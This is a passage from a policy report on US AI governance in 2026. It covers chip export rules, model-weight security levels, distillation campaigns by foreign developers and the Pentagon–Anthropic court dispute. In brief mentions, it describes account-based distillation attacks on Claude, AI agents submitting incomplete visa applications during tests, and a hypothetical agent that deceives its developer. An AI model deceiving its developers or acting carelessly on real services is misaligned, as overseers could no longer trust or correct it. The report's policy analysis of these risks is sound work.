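2. It considers indirect use. A Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese company counts towards the threshold.
3. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships the chips.
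4. After delivery, the data centre needs permission before it takes on customers that would push it over the threshold.

This is a licensing requirement, not a ban, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it.

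A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. It doesn't apply to recipients with an American headquarters or parent if the supplier files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips sent to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Four months earlier, Commerce had made it easier for the Emirati government to get AI chips without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*).

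This provision may be harder for small foreign buyers than for large American ones. The rule abolishes the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, so a Brazilian university that wants one server with eight chips would probably need its supplier to get a licence. An American company's Brazilian subsidiary could receive the same server without one.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. Factories need a licence to supply certain advanced chips unless BIS accepts the designer. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt designers headquartered in Israel unless they already have BIS's approval.

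BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Commerce therefore no longer has an export-control category for weights. To stop a company from sending them abroad, it would have to write a new rule or send a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic, which would raise the same legal doubts.

The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company could still rent American chips there unless another restriction applied. This may be a gap, but American officials can inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia.

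### How many chips reach the threshold

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. The formula includes bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers.

The National Law Review used the manufacturers' performance claims to estimate TPP for two Nvidia chips, the H200 and the newer B300. The speeds below follow from its estimates.

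| | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second | 1,979 | 13,500 |
| Bits per number | 8 | 4 |
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 54,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed 12 million | 758 | 223 |

The H200 does half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same. The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import every year without a licence.

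If Chinese companies rented 757 H200s at one data centre, just below the threshold, and ran them at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about 193 days to do 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more operations than this has systemic risk. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $7 million. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so companies that stayed below the threshold could train a substantial model but not a leading one.

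A Chinese company could rent chips from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. This would let it run separate experiments or serve more customers. If it connected the sites for one large training run, they would probably count as a single data centre.

A government would struggle to spot a data centre of this size from its electricity use. The 758 H200s fit in 95 servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, these would draw roughly one megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Enforcement near the threshold therefore depends mainly on customer records, which are much easier to falsify than a power bill.

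### Does Commerce have the power to do this?

BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power, like providing software that customers use remotely, was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The House has passed the bill, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

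Commerce has a better case here than it had against Anthropic, because an advanced chip is clearly a controlled good, while the status of a model as controlled technology is disputed. BIS can argue that it is licensing the chip's shipment and merely asking who will use it. That argument is much weaker if a Malaysian company that has owned its chips for a year signs a new customer, because the chips don't move. BIS nevertheless treats the new use as a "transfer" within Malaysia that needs permission.

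BIS also says some earlier rentals were illegal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the requirement always covered chips that a Chinese company bought for a foreign data centre, and chips for data centres where such a company used more than half the computing power. It wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

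BIS's reading is plausible for a data centre built for one Chinese customer, since the chips were "for" that customer in the ordinary sense. It is less convincing for an operator that happened to rent 55% of its capacity to such a customer. BIS's May 2025 guidance also counts against the reading, because it described this business only as a warning sign of other violations, which is odd if much of it was already forbidden. An operator that followed that guidance now has to decide whether to report itself for something it believed was legal.

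The practical penalty may be losing access to future chips. Morrison Foerster notes that existing data centres that don't get a licence in time could "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs Nvidia's next chips may therefore comply even if it expects to win in court.

### Selling chips to China

The United States restricts China's use of rented chips but allows some chip sales to China. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell H200-class chips there case by case. For each type of chip, exporters may send China and Macau at most half the number they ship for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). They also have to show that the sales won't use up manufacturing capacity needed for American customers, and the Chinese buyer has to screen remote users.

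The cap is high compared with the threshold for rentals. If American customers bought 100,000 H200s, exporters could apply to sell up to 50,000 to China, about 66 times the number that would trigger a licence requirement for a foreign data centre.

Renting can give Chinese companies better chips than they are allowed to buy, which is a reason to treat renting and buying differently. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The post, relayed by Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, is weak evidence of how much each company used them. The difference in quality also doesn't explain why the rental threshold covers H200s.

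### Smuggling and enforcement

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. US agents inspected the company with Singapore's police, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

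The case became a political dispute in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay had little to do with the difficulty of tracing chips. A government that wants stronger chip controls therefore also has to decide how much diplomatic trouble it will accept.

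The United States also depends on other governments for evidence. Singapore is investigating whether someone falsely declared that servers were going to Malaysia, and Malaysia is checking whether chips were re-exported. Stan reports that under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements, which adds some pressure. Senators have also proposed that the Commerce Department track the location of AI chips.

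Suppliers can help enforce restrictions, but a simple rule may not achieve much. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November Nvidia told data centres that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. A large data centre could meet this condition and still give Chinese customers access to thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware also reports that B300 chips had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

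None of these cases shows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. For rentals, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remotely rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the rule removed that quarter and nothing replaced it, the remaining chips would take a third longer to do the same work, so an average six-month project would take eight months. Moonshot AI expects a longer delay, presumably because it relies on rentals more than most. Delays will be shorter if BIS grants many licences or Chinese chips replace the rented ones.

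### Closing off compute at home

The November rule lets American developers use as many chips as they can afford. A government that wanted to control who trains frontier models domestically could give itself priority in buying chips, require licenses for large training runs, or buy most of the chips for its own project. Some of these policies could affect universities and small firms more than they affect large developers, even though universities and small firms train much smaller models.

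Under priority allocation, suppliers have to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Customers without long contracts are likely to lose out. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips. Large developers have reserved 70,000, and everyone else rents the other 30,000 by the hour. If the government takes 20,000 and the company honours its long contracts, the hourly customers lose two thirds of their chips, although the total has fallen by only a fifth. A university could lose its computing time halfway through an experiment, and a small firm might be unable to serve its customers. The government could instead order suppliers to cut every customer's access by a fifth, but that would break the large developers' contracts.

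Licensing large training runs would interfere much less with small users. A developer would need permission before using more than a set amount of compute to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was milder, requiring companies only to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations. The 757 H200s in the earlier example would need more than five years to perform that many operations, so few universities would come close.

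Small firms could still need a licence if the law counted compute that somebody else had already used. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model might add less than 1% to the compute used to train it, but could need the same licence as the original developer. The law should therefore count only new training, with separate rules for adaptations that add a dangerous capability. The threshold would also become less useful as training methods improved. Lowering it would catch more of the dangerous models, but would eventually bring in universities too.

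The most drastic option is a government project that needs so many chips that others can't train comparable models. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow this. The government could require companies to accept its contracts and control the distribution of the materials and services it needs. This would create a "de-facto ban" on frontier training elsewhere without formal nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that the government's ability to do this in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

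Such a project could harm universities and small firms even though they don't train frontier models. AI companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer customers' requests. If the project took those chips, companies might raise their prices or withdraw hosted models, and a small firm whose product relied on a withdrawn model would have to find a replacement. Academics could keep running open-weight models on older chips, but they would have less computing power for testing new models.

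The government could limit this damage by reserving some chips for outsiders before the project starts. If it controlled a million chips, 1% would give 100 research groups 100 chips each. That is enough to run Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, so each group could study it on its own hardware. Someone outside the project should allocate the chips, because the project's managers would have a reason to refuse researchers who wanted to check their work.

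## Protecting what has been closed

When a company withholds a model, law-abiding customers and university researchers lose access at once. A foreign intelligence service may lose nothing if it can copy the weights from a poorly protected server. In that case, the closure still sacrifices research and outside scrutiny, but delays only people who can't break in. A government that wants to keep a model from a rival state therefore has to consider whether the developer can protect the weights from that state.

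### How closed assets escape

Thieves can copy weights, methods can leak, staff can talk or change jobs, other laboratories can make the same discovery, and competitors can distil a model they can use.

Weights are the easiest of these assets to guard, because they sit in a large file that a company can keep in a few places. The company can also limit how fast data leaves the building. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 93 days. The limit would do little to protect a thousand-word description of a training method, which could be sent in about a twentieth of a second.

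Methods are much harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways outsiders could get hold of them. The 20 experts consulted for the report worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords.

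A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method. However, the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

Security cannot stop others from rediscovering a secret method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a secret method that halves training compute gives its holder a lead of about eight months, or less if a competitor soon finds it too.

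### RAND's five security levels

In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five cumulative levels of security for model weights, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to methods, and several of the measures below come from their version.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources, at most | Examples of what it requires |
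|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, encrypted disks and networks |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or one employee with access | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
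| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Sensitive networks cut off from the internet, two people present for the most sensitive access, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Isolated and shielded buildings, government-style clearances, no remote work on protected methods |

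RAND says that security levels 1 to 4 should "likely" stop the attackers each is designed for, but that a company at level 5 could only "plausibly" claim to stop most of the operations that level is meant to counter.

### Where companies stand

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met level 3. Lisa Thiergart, who works on a standard for level 5, was somewhat more favourable in an undated talk, *Security*. She thought most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4. She stressed that companies don't disclose their level publicly, so her estimate is an informed guess. If she is right, most of these companies could not have relied on stopping even a routine operation by a leading state.

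In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo argued that companies' own promises were also modest. Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He argued that companies promised little because they bear only part of the harm if somebody steals or sabotages their models, and because those that spend heavily on security fall behind competitors that don't.

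### What the top level would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres at level 5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and to build small prototypes first. He wrote in 2025 that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against the most capable states.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the level 5 standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to make this protection possible by 2028 or 2029. They don't expect companies to adopt it immediately, but they want companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. That requires starting early on buildings and on chips with stronger built-in security. They intend the standard mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research.

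Their design would slow some work considerably. Weights would stay in a sealed part of the network inside a single building, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data to other buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training one model across several sites may therefore be impossible or require very different methods.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape how a company works, but they don't estimate how much research would be lost. The amount matters because security can slow research enough to erase the lead it protects. Suppose level 5 slows a company's research by 20%, and that preventing theft would otherwise add six months to its lead over a rival. After 30 months the company has lost six months of progress, which cancels the gain from preventing theft. With a 5% slowdown, it would take ten years to lose those six months.

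### A recording device at OpenAI

A recent criminal case shows how little equipment someone might need to collect a company's secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 30 September 2026. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and dealings with the government.

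On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

Officials initially presented the case as a threat to national security. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (Metz and Mekelburg) reports that prosecutors cited the staffer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project. By November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. *'No spy story'* (Hindustan Times) reports that they later said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens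 of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Even good protection for those files would not stop someone from recording a research meeting.

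In an earlier case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, alleging that he took more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies based in China, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. The files concerned the design of Google's supercomputing data centres, which train and run large models.

### Distillation by foreign developers

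A company can distil a competitor's model using only accounts, without breaking in. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) breaks the total down into over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

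That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Resellers made detection even harder by mixing these requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

OpenAI made similar complaints to a House committee that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The volume of exchanges may have grown since. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary of Anthropic's September findings, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba.

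The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese developers and said that distillation was the core of the developers' strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China rejects the accusations.

Some details in the agencies' advisory are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 did not come out until that August. The agencies may have merged lists for several models.

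The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so if they are right, a competitor can start to benefit from a model within weeks of its release.

The agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious patterns, share information, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm innocent customers. A safety researcher who sends a model thousands of similar test questions may look like a distiller, and might then publish results based on altered answers.

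Blocking accounts also leaves other routes open. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. A company could close nearly every route only by keeping its model in-house. Better detection can still slow foreign developers down, as Z.AI's delayed November release suggests.

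### Vetting and compartments

Companies can reduce leaks by checking staff more thoroughly and telling each of them less. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, in which people with more access face deeper checks, closer monitoring and restrictions after they leave. They call this the closest private companies can feasibly get to government clearances, and don't know whether it would be enough at level 5. Nevo thinks better screening may require changes to employment law, for which the rules on nuclear power plants offer a precedent.

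The stricter measures affect employees' private lives. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include compulsory reporting of relationships and reviews of what staff publish or post on social media. At level 5, they add on-site living quarters. The experts they consulted largely agreed that such security was necessary to protect against states and very costly, but disagreed about when it was worth it.

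Compartments limit each researcher to part of the work, which reduces what a spy can learn but also prevents useful conversations. In a group of 100 researchers who may all talk to each other, 4,950 pairs could compare notes. If the company splits them into five sealed teams of 20, a spy in one team can learn about only a fifth of the work, but the number of pairs falls to 950. About four fifths of the possible conversations are lost, including some that would have produced a new idea or exposed a mistake.

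Compartmentalisation may hinder safety reviewers most, because someone who sees only one part of a system can miss a dangerous combination of parts. At level 5, RAND's framework bars people from working in more than one of the top compartments. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent a reviewer from examining the whole system. A company would have to make an exception for a few heavily vetted reviewers and accept that each would be a valuable target for spies.

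An AI assistant with access to all of a company's code can reveal one team's secrets to another, so the company would also need to restrict what the assistant can read for each team.

### Limits on foreign staff

Excluding foreign nationals is simpler than investigating people individually, but nationality is a crude test of loyalty. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him, and his lawyers said he was about to become a citizen. A rule strict enough to exclude him would also exclude many people who have lived in the United States for years.

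Whether a rule excluding foreign nationals is worthwhile depends on how many researchers it removes and how likely they are to steal secrets compared with their colleagues. Suppose a team of 20 includes eight foreign nationals, and one in 1,000 people of any nationality would steal secrets. Removing the eight costs the team 40% of its researchers and lowers the expected number of thieves from 0.020 to 0.012. If foreign nationals were ten times as likely to steal as their colleagues, the same loss of staff would lower the number from 0.092 to 0.012, a much larger benefit. These rates are invented, and assuming the higher one would require evidence.

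A government considering such a rule should get staff numbers for each team from companies, because one team could lose most of its specialists even if the company as a whole would lose few. It should also consider where those people would go, since a researcher forced out of an American laboratory may join a foreign one and take years of unwritten knowledge with them.

### How long can each asset stay secret?

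The periods below are rough judgements based on the evidence above and on how quickly competitors have caught up. They assume that the owner wants to keep the asset secret and that the attacker wants it.

| Asset | Against criminals and competitors | Against a leading state that makes it a priority | What is likely to end the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple training method | Weeks to a year | Days to weeks | Conversation, job moves, rediscovery |
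| Complete training code and data | A year or more at level 3 | Months, unless the company reaches level 5 | An insider's copy, or a competitor's own version |
| Weights | The model's useful life at level 3 | No dependable period below level 5 | Theft |
| Abilities of a model on sale | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Distillation, open-weight substitutes |
| Abilities of a model used only in-house | Months at level 3, possibly longer | No dependable period below level 5 | Theft, insiders, independent development |

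Compute is left out because governments restrict it by controlling chips, not through secrecy. The estimates for simple methods are the least certain because some discoveries stay valuable for weeks and others for years.

An official can compare these periods with the delay a proposed closure is meant to achieve. If the aim is to keep weights from criminals for six months, level 3 security should be a condition of the closure. If the aim is to keep them from a leading state for two years, the necessary protection may not exist until 2028 or later, and the government should not count that delay as a benefit before then.

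## Legal and institutional tools for controlling developers

When a company won't pay for the security a government wants, or won't supply a model on the government's terms, officials can try to persuade, pay or force it. The table lists the main American tools, starting with the mildest.

| Tool | Legal basis | What it can compel | Precedent | Limit in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | None needed | Nothing | Seven AI companies' commitments to President Biden, July 2023 | Courts can't enforce it |
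| Incident reporting | A statute | Facts about specified events | A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure | Agencies can demand only what the statute covers |
| Procurement terms | Federal contracting law | Promises from companies that want the contract | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, January 2026 | Officials can't end a contract to punish the supplier's speech |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 or 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Removal of a product from covered government work | Anthropic, March 2026 | Unsettled: Anthropic won under one statute and lost under the other |
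| Equity stake | Negotiation, using money from Congress | Whatever the share agreement allows | Intel, August 2025 | Demanding shares without legal authority may be unlawful |
| Defense Production Act order | A 1950 statute | Priority for government orders | Ventilators, 2020 | May not reach new products or changed terms |
| Seizure with compensation | A statute, subject to the Fifth Amendment | Transfer of property | Railways, 1917 | A president can't seize companies without legal authority, and the owners must get a fair price |

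### Soft nationalisation

The researchers who proposed the term "soft nationalisation" use it for a gradual process in which a government adds policy measures until it has much more control over what a private industry builds and who uses it. In an ordinary nationalisation, by contrast, the state takes ownership of a company. The researchers' examples of such measures include government staff stationed inside laboratories, seats on company boards, licences for large training runs and lists of approved customers. They expect the United States to adopt more of these measures as its security concerns grow, and regulation to become harder to distinguish from nationalisation.

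The researchers think this is more likely than a takeover, partly because American policymakers credit private competition with the country's lead in AI, and a takeover would end that competition. A takeover would also be very hard to carry out, because the leading laboratories are, or belong to, some of the world's most valuable companies, and those companies have built their plans around them. A government that can get the access and restrictions it wants through contracts and rules also has little reason to buy the company. The researchers still regard a takeover as a possible last resort.

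The events of 2026 mostly support this prediction. The US government blacklisted a developer, used export controls to cut off access to two of its models, set up classified testing and got six companies to sign an accord, all without taking ownership. But the theory assumes that a government will combine its tools to meet its security needs, and in 2026 officials worked against each other. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from its systems, other agencies were arranging to use the company's newest one.

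### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the mildest of these tools. Its signatories accept outside safety audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary.

A voluntary accord with AI developers is quick to make because it doesn't need Congress, and it can cover matters that no existing law does. But a company can stop complying when its promise becomes expensive to keep, and the accord doesn't bind competitors that never signed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes punish a company for breaking a public promise, as it has done over privacy policies. The FTC would have to show that the promise misled customers in a way that mattered to them, which would be difficult if the promise concerned something like a board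 committee.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI policy. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; and Scott Kupor. The members include the vice president and the defence secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the charter. Condoleezza Rice, who in 2001 reaffirmed the government's policy on open fundamental research, is an outside participant.

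The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the adoption started the task force's 120-day period, so its recommendations are due by 12 February 2027 unless the White House extends its work. The task force will also commission a report from the president's science advisers on threats to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

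Michael will build the task force's most concrete project, a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents. Clayton told an interviewer that the task force is considering making reports compulsory. He gave the example of a group of Anthropic's AI agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

The charter may limit what the task force can propose. According to Hindustan Times, it asks for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", and officials expect industry to remain the main manager of risk. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* adds that Trump has rejected calls for new regulations. But a general duty to report AI incidents would probably need a new law. The nearest federal model is the 2022 statute on critical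 infrastructure, which directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to require reports of major attacks within 72 hours. That statute would cover an AI agent that broke into a power company, but not one that deceived its developer during training.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs. The Act lets the government collect information about the industries that supply its defence needs. An administration could use the Act to require reporting again, but a court might question whether a permanent duty to report every jailbreak counts as studying industrial capacity.

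### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

Most of what is known about how these tools work against an unwilling developer comes from one dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

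In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law wasn't written to address what AI makes possible. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully is a weak safeguard against mass surveillance.

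The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the broader argument that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

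### The threats and the designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

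Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

The formal designation is dated 3 March. The Pentagon justified it with a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, so the written reasons came after the announcement. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

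### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic went to two courts.

It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in the federal district court in San Francisco. Congress passed the original version of this law in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Before using it, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

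On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had punished the company without a prior hearing, misapplied the statute, and acted without adequate reasons. By then nobody disputed that Anthropic can't reach or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin also held that the statute gave Hegseth no power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

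The second challenge concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains for federal purchases, and went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. It weighed a financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of the case.

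On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by its contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but thought them irrelevant. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the ruling depended heavily on the statute's words "otherwise manipulate". The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which doesn't require bad intent.

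Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly does not pose the kind of risk this law covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Henderson's reading seems better for a law about hidden threats. Almost any software supplier "arranges" what its product will do, so the majority's definition could cover a translation program that refuses to process classified files. The majority's reading has one practical advantage, because a commander whose system refuses an order mid-operation has the same problem whatever the designer intended. But a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan for it by testing the product or choosing another one, and can't plan for hidden sabotage in the same way.

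### Where the dispute stands

Both rulings are in force because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

These limits are much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, the Justice Department told the California court that the § 3252 designation still let contractors use Claude for other customers. The department said they could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

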